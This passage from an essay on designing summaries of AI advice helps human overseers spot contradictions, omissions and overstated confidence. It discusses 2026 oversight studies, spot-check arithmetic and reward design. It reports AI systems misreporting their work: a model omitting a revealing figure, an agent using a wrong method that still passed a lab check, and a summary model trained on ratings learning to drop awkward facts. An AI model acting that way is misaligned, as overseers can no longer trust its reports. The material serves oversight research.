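| Linked premises | "This rests on a 35% chance of failure if the bank renews a loan in March (page 9), four years of punctual deliveries of standard motors (page 4) and a clean audit (page 6)." |
| For and against | "For: a clean audit and four years of punctual deliveries. Against: two former customers left over late shipments, and the analysis recommends a second supplier." |
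| What would change it | "This would change if the bank refused to renew the loan, which would raise the chance of failure from 35% to 70%, or if you ordered anything but standard motors." |

The next table shows which faults a reader could notice without opening the analysis. E marks answers that have some support from an experiment on a similar task, and R marks answers based on reasoning alone. None of the experiments used these formats on a memo like this one.

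| Format | Contradiction | Overstated certainty | Dropped condition | Widened scope | Omitted contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom line alone | No (R) | No (R) | No (R) | No (R) | No (R) |
| Probability and confidence | Perhaps (R) | Yes (E) | No (R) | No (R) | No (R) |
| Linked premises | Perhaps (R) | Yes (E) | Yes (E) | Yes (R) | No (R) |
| For and against | Yes (E) | Yes (R) | No (R) | No (R) | Yes (R) |
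| What would change it | Perhaps (R) | Yes (E) | Yes (E) | Yes (R) | No (R) |

Experiments on probability words support keeping the number, because figures brought readers much closer to the intended meaning. Those experiments didn't test whether readers notice that "35%" conflicts with "will deliver". The evidence that readers can notice a contradiction comes from Park's experiment, in which most readers spotted one, though they had been asked to look for errors. Trials of arguments for and against had mixed results.

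The linked premises leave out the lost customers because a list of what a conclusion rests on has no place for evidence against it. "What would change it" also leaves them out, because it covers only future events and the customers have already gone. The case for and against includes them but omits the loan, unless the writer happens to think of it as an argument. No single format exposes all five faults, but the last two together do.

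A confidence level such as "moderate" adds little here, because the manufacturer already learns from the sentence about the loan what is uncertain and when it will be resolved.

### Requirements, assumptions and false confidence

The closest experiments to this comparison are in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which studied an agent that browses the web to answer questions, such as how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In a first study with 12 employees of a large technology company, the agent failed to find the youth ticket price in six attempts and used an estimate instead. Participants noticed in only three of the six, although the agent's steps were on the screen.

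The researchers then tried three shorter displays on 12 people, most of whom had taken part before. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and another was a written explanation with phrases linked to screenshots. The third, called a specification, listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants correctly judged 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart, 12 with the linked explanation and 15 with the specification. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows little besides the process.

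Each display came with its own set of questions, so easier questions may explain the specification's lead. The researchers therefore ran a fairer test with 12 new participants. Everyone could see the agent's full record, and half the time they also had the requirements, the assumptions and highlighted evidence. Accuracy was 77% with these additions and 73% without them. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers in each condition, and that the small gain in accuracy came from accepting two more right answers.

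The additions did make people more confident in their mistakes. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the additions and 3.6 without. The researchers suspect the green ticks beside each requirement were the cause. They had filled in the checklist from the agent's account, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported as met got a tick.

The study had too few participants to rule out a useful improvement, but it does give a reason to be careful with the two table cells on dropped conditions that depend on it. Readers can notice an assumption when it is listed, but a tick beside it makes them more likely to move on. The supplier memo should therefore present a premise as a fact from the analysis, such as "35% if the bank renews the loan", without a mark certifying it. The summary should also list what the system looked for and couldn't find.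 One participant preferred the specification because the other displays had suggested confidence "when there really wasn't any".

### Quotations instead of links

Readers often ignore links. *Show me the evidence* cites a study in which people opened at least one source only 22 to 28% of the time. In the paper's own experiment, 208 participants could see the evidence with one click, without leaving the screen, and they rated it the most useful information they had. They used it less when the AI system also gave a written explanation, which suggests that a summary should show the evidence before any commentary on it.

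*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes a system that picks out the web pages an agent relied on and opens them for the reader, with the agent's search filters restored and the relevant text highlighted. This removes a lot of reading, because only about a quarter of the steps mattered for checking the answer in 96 agent records that the researchers labelled by hand.

Fourteen people checked eight answers each, half with this system and half with ordinary source links. They used the evidence pages in all 56 trials where they had them, usually right after reading the answer. When the agent was wrong, they found the right answer in 19 of 28 trials with the evidence pages and 17 of 28 with links, a difference that chance could easily explain. Their confidence rose much more clearly, from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7.

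They also worked faster, averaging 130 seconds per successful check compared with 168 with links. At those speeds, an overseer could check about 27 answers an hour instead of 21, and would catch more errors in total even if the catch rate per answer stayed the same.

These results partly answer the objection that nobody will read anything added to a summary. People in an experiment about checking are unusually willing to check, but quoting the passage on the page at least spares readers the decision to open a link. Suppose 80% of readers would read a quotation, 25% would open a link to it, and 60% of those who see the passage notice the fault. Then s is 0.48 with the quotation and 0.15 with the link. If one reader in ten opens the full analysis and has the same 60% chance of noticing the fault, the catch rates are 0.49 and 0.20. Of these assumed figures, only the 25% is close to a measured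 one.

### A right answer from the wrong method

Some faults don't show in the conclusion. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, describes a laboratory that tests AI agents on routine biology tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the group. The agent measured one fly and used it to represent all of them.

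That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the result fell within the permitted error and passed the laboratory's check. Only a review of the agent's work revealed what it had done. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The same method might have given a wrong result for another group of flies.

A summary could have exposed this by giving the number of flies behind the average. Giving the number of shipments would likewise help with the supplier. "Four years of punctual deliveries" could mean 200 shipments or four, and a reader who knows the number can judge how much the record is worth.

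But keeping everything isn't practical. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 7,230 words of messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Passi and Singh recommend "actionable, not exhaustive" transparency, meaning that designers should pick out the details that would let a user recognise a failure in time to act.

One such detail in the laboratory was a plot of two leg positions. A fly's left and right legs alternate when it walks, so a researcher could quickly check that the lines moved in opposite directions. If they didn't, something earlier in the analysis had gone wrong. Some errors don't show in the plot, though. Some programming languages count video frames from zero and others from one, and an agent that confuses them attaches every label to the wrong frame while the plot still looks plausible.

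Passi and Singh also recommend that users be able to click any part of an agent's output to see the steps behind it. This would shorten a reader's search, but experience with source links suggests that many readers won't click. Passi and Singh's fieldwork shows in detail how such errors escape notice, but it doesn't measure how common the errors are or whether the recommendations work.

### Who should write the summary

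The model that gave the advice costs the least to use as the summary's author and has the most direct access to its own work. But it may choose premises that make its conclusion look good, as Claude Opus 5 did when it left a revealing figure out of its accounting answer. Passi and Singh call an agent's explanation of its own actions a "poor, if not harmful, substitute" for a reliable audit.

A separate model can write the summary from the analysis with the conclusion removed, so it has no conclusion to justify. However, hiding answers from checkers helped only slightly. The second model can also make the same misreadings as the first, or make claims too broad when shortening them.

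Developers could limit that last problem by having the second model copy whole sentences instead of writing its own. Ordinary software can then confirm that each sentence appears in the analysis. Copying only part of a sentence could mislead the reader, because "a 35% chance of failure" is an accurate quotation but leaves out the loan mentioned later in the same sentence. The model can still choose the wrong sentences. The evidence finder that Zhang and colleagues built missed about one in seven of the pages that people had marked as relevant.

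A person who knows what the reader has to decide can choose what to keep in the summary better than either model. An aide might know that the manufacturer plans to order a non-standard motor in June, which makes the scope of the evidence the most important caveat. But people leave out important caveats too, as they did in the Iraq white paper and in condensing the Columbia engineers' briefing. Having a person write the summary also takes time that the AI system was supposed to save.

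For most advice, it makes sense for the advising model to write the conclusion and a separate model to choose the quotations beneath it, with a person reviewing both when the stakes are high. In a survey of 203 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 50% required additional human review for high-risk changes, and only 12% used another AI tool to review code that an agent had written.

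### When readers reward the summary

Suppose a company trains its summary-writing model on readers' ratings. Readers are short of time and like a clear answer, so they rate summaries slightly lower when they include awkward facts. Training then makes the model leave those facts out more often. This can happen without anyone intending it, and every sentence in the summaries may still be accurate.

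The damage is that a summary without a warning stops being reassuring. In an invented example, 30% of memos have a serious problem. At first, the model includes a warning for 90% of those memos and 10% of the sound ones. A memo without a warning then has about a 5% chance of a serious problem:

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.05

After training on ratings, the model warns about only 30% of the problem memos and 3% of the sound ones. The chance that a memo without a warning has a problem rises to about 24%, close to the 30% a reader would assume without any summary. Readers see fewer warnings and may conclude that the advice has improved.

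Existing research makes this worry reasonable. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that users prefer fluent, agreeable text that inspires confidence, even when it makes them less sceptical. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) adds that people judging under time pressure make errors that training then builds into the system. Bowkis and colleagues say that human approval doesn't indicate correctness on tasks that are hard to supervise.

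Readers' opinions of a format can also mislead. Zhang's participants rated the evidence pages much better than links for identifying problems (4.0 out of 5, compared with 2.6), yet they corrected only two more wrong answers with them. In the three-display study, however, people ranked the specification highest on average, and it had the best results. A developer can't tell whether readers' preferences are a good guide without measuring the errors they catch.

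A better reward would depend on the reader's decision. The developer could give the summary to one group of readers and the full analysis to careful reviewers, then reward the model when the two groups make the same choice. This is slower and more expensive than collecting ratings, and any mistakes the reviewers make would affect the reward.

### How to show a mismatch

When software finds a possible mismatch, the least intrusive way to flag it is a note beside the conclusion, such as "conflicts with page 12". The note appears where the reader is already looking, but the reader has to turn to page 12 to find out whether the conflict matters.

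Two quotations remove that step:

| Conclusion | Analysis, page 12 |
|---|---|
| "You can rely on this supplier alone." | "Use this supplier only alongside a second one." |

The manufacturer doesn't have to trust the software that found the conflict. Ten of Zhang's 14 participants said in interviews that highlighting directed them to the relevant evidence. An omission is harder to show because the conclusion contains nothing to quote, but the software can still display the sentence about the two lost customers under a heading such as "Not mentioned in the conclusion".

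A stronger option is to require a response. Before signing the contract, the manufacturer would have to keep the conclusion, adopt the recommendation on page 12 or send the memo back for correction. This makes the warning harder to overlook and leaves a record of the choice. If people are asked too often, though, they will click any option to dismiss the request, so it should appear at a milestone such as signing a contract and not whenever someone opens a draft. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, and 11 preferred that the agent check in at key milestones. Another two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened.

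Oversight can also be unfair to the person doing it. Passi and Singh use Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. An official who must click "accept" to finish the day's work, and has no time or authority to do anything else, is in that position. Passi and Singh therefore want organisations to specify who can stop an agent, require it to repeat the work or contest its output.

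The strongest option is to withhold the conclusion until somebody resolves the conflict. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the flags are right. If v is the share of flags that are correct, g is the increase in the chance of catching the fault and L is the loss from acting on it, then

average benefit of withholding = v × g × L

The savings below assume that L is $100,000 and g is 0.5, both invented values. In the earlier example of a checker with 93% accuracy, 89% of flags were correct when faulty reports were common, so withholding would save about $44,500 per flag. When one report in 100 was faulty, only 12% of flags were correct, and the saving would fall to $6,000. A delay that costs $10,000 would therefore be worthwhile only in the first case. Two quotations are enough for most advice, and withholding makes sense mainly for irreversible actions.

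### Random spot checks

Summaries and checkers both miss some faults, so somebody should occasionally read a whole analysis. People who work with agents already do this informally. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct, but by that standard the single fruit fly example would also have been approved.

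The developers' shortcuts are understandable. In the survey of 203 developers, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Checking only what looks suspicious can miss such problems, and a memo with a smooth, confident and wrong conclusion is the least likely to attract attention.

Readers' attention also fades. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a small study in which four software engineers became less engaged as a task went on. So a random number generator, rather than a reader, should select memos for full review before anyone has read their summaries. The reviewer should then read the whole analysis and look up its main sources.

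The chance that n random checks find at least one fault is

1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ

where p is the share of faulty memos and d is the chance that a reviewer notices the fault. If one memo in ten is faulty and d is 0.6, 20 checks have a 71% chance of finding at least one and 50 checks have a 95% chance. If only one memo in 100 is faulty, 50 checks have just a 26% chance.

Spot checks are therefore good at revealing that an adviser has a common problem but poor at catching a rare disaster. They protect few individual decisions, because a manufacturer who fully checks one memo in 20 still acts on the other 19 without a full check. They are mainly useful for measuring how good the advice is. Without them, an overseer who sees no errors can't tell whether the advice is good or only looks good.

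If 50 random checks find no faults, the manufacturer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 6% of memos have a fault that the reviewer would notice. But if the reviewer notices the fault in only 60% of faulty memos (d = 0.6), up to 10% of all memos could still be faulty. Reviewers who know the subject would notice more faults, which would narrow that gap.

The reviewer also needs the full record. Passi and Singh advise organisations to adopt an agent only if they get access to logs after an incident and the right to an independent assessment. Spot checks would need similar access before any incident. If the provider withholds the reasoning trace, a reviewer can still check the written analysis and its sources.

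### Keeping the summary short

Each added caveat leaves less attention for the others. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' controlled study found the amount of material overwhelming, and one predicted that in everyday use they would check only some of the requirements. If a reader takes in three caveats at random, they will always see the important one in a list of three, but only one time in four in a list of twelve.

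The solution is to include a caveat only if it could change what the reader does. A second supplier is worth its cost when the chance of failure is above 32%. The loan doesn't affect that decision, since 35% and 70% are both above 32%. But a 70% risk might persuade the manufacturer to drop this supplier, so the loan condition should stay. Anything that could lower the 35% estimate below 32% should stay too. A currency adjustment that moves the estimate by a tenth of a point can go in an annex, as in the layered reports that CETaS proposed.

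To apply this test, an AI system needs information about the decision that it may not have. The manufacturer can provide it by stating the threshold and the planned order when asking for advice.

Some decision-makers will refuse anything longer than they are used to, and research on messages gives them some support. Harvard Kennedy School advises writers that people are more likely to read, understand and respond to short messages, citing an experiment with emails to 7,002 school district leaders. But those emails made a request, and a request can get many responses even if it hides a reason to refuse.

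The additions can be short. The forty-word bottom line given earlier for the supplier memo avoids all five faults, and quotations of about that length would expose those faults in a bad conclusion. The facts were easy to choose there because the faults were known in advance. Someone summarizing twelve pages has to find the important facts without that help, and a longer analysis may have more of them than fit in forty words.

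*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) lists limited attention and limited expertise as separate bottlenecks in human supervision. Even a few perfectly chosen quotations help only with attention. The manufacturer would still need expertise to judge whether 35% was the right estimate.
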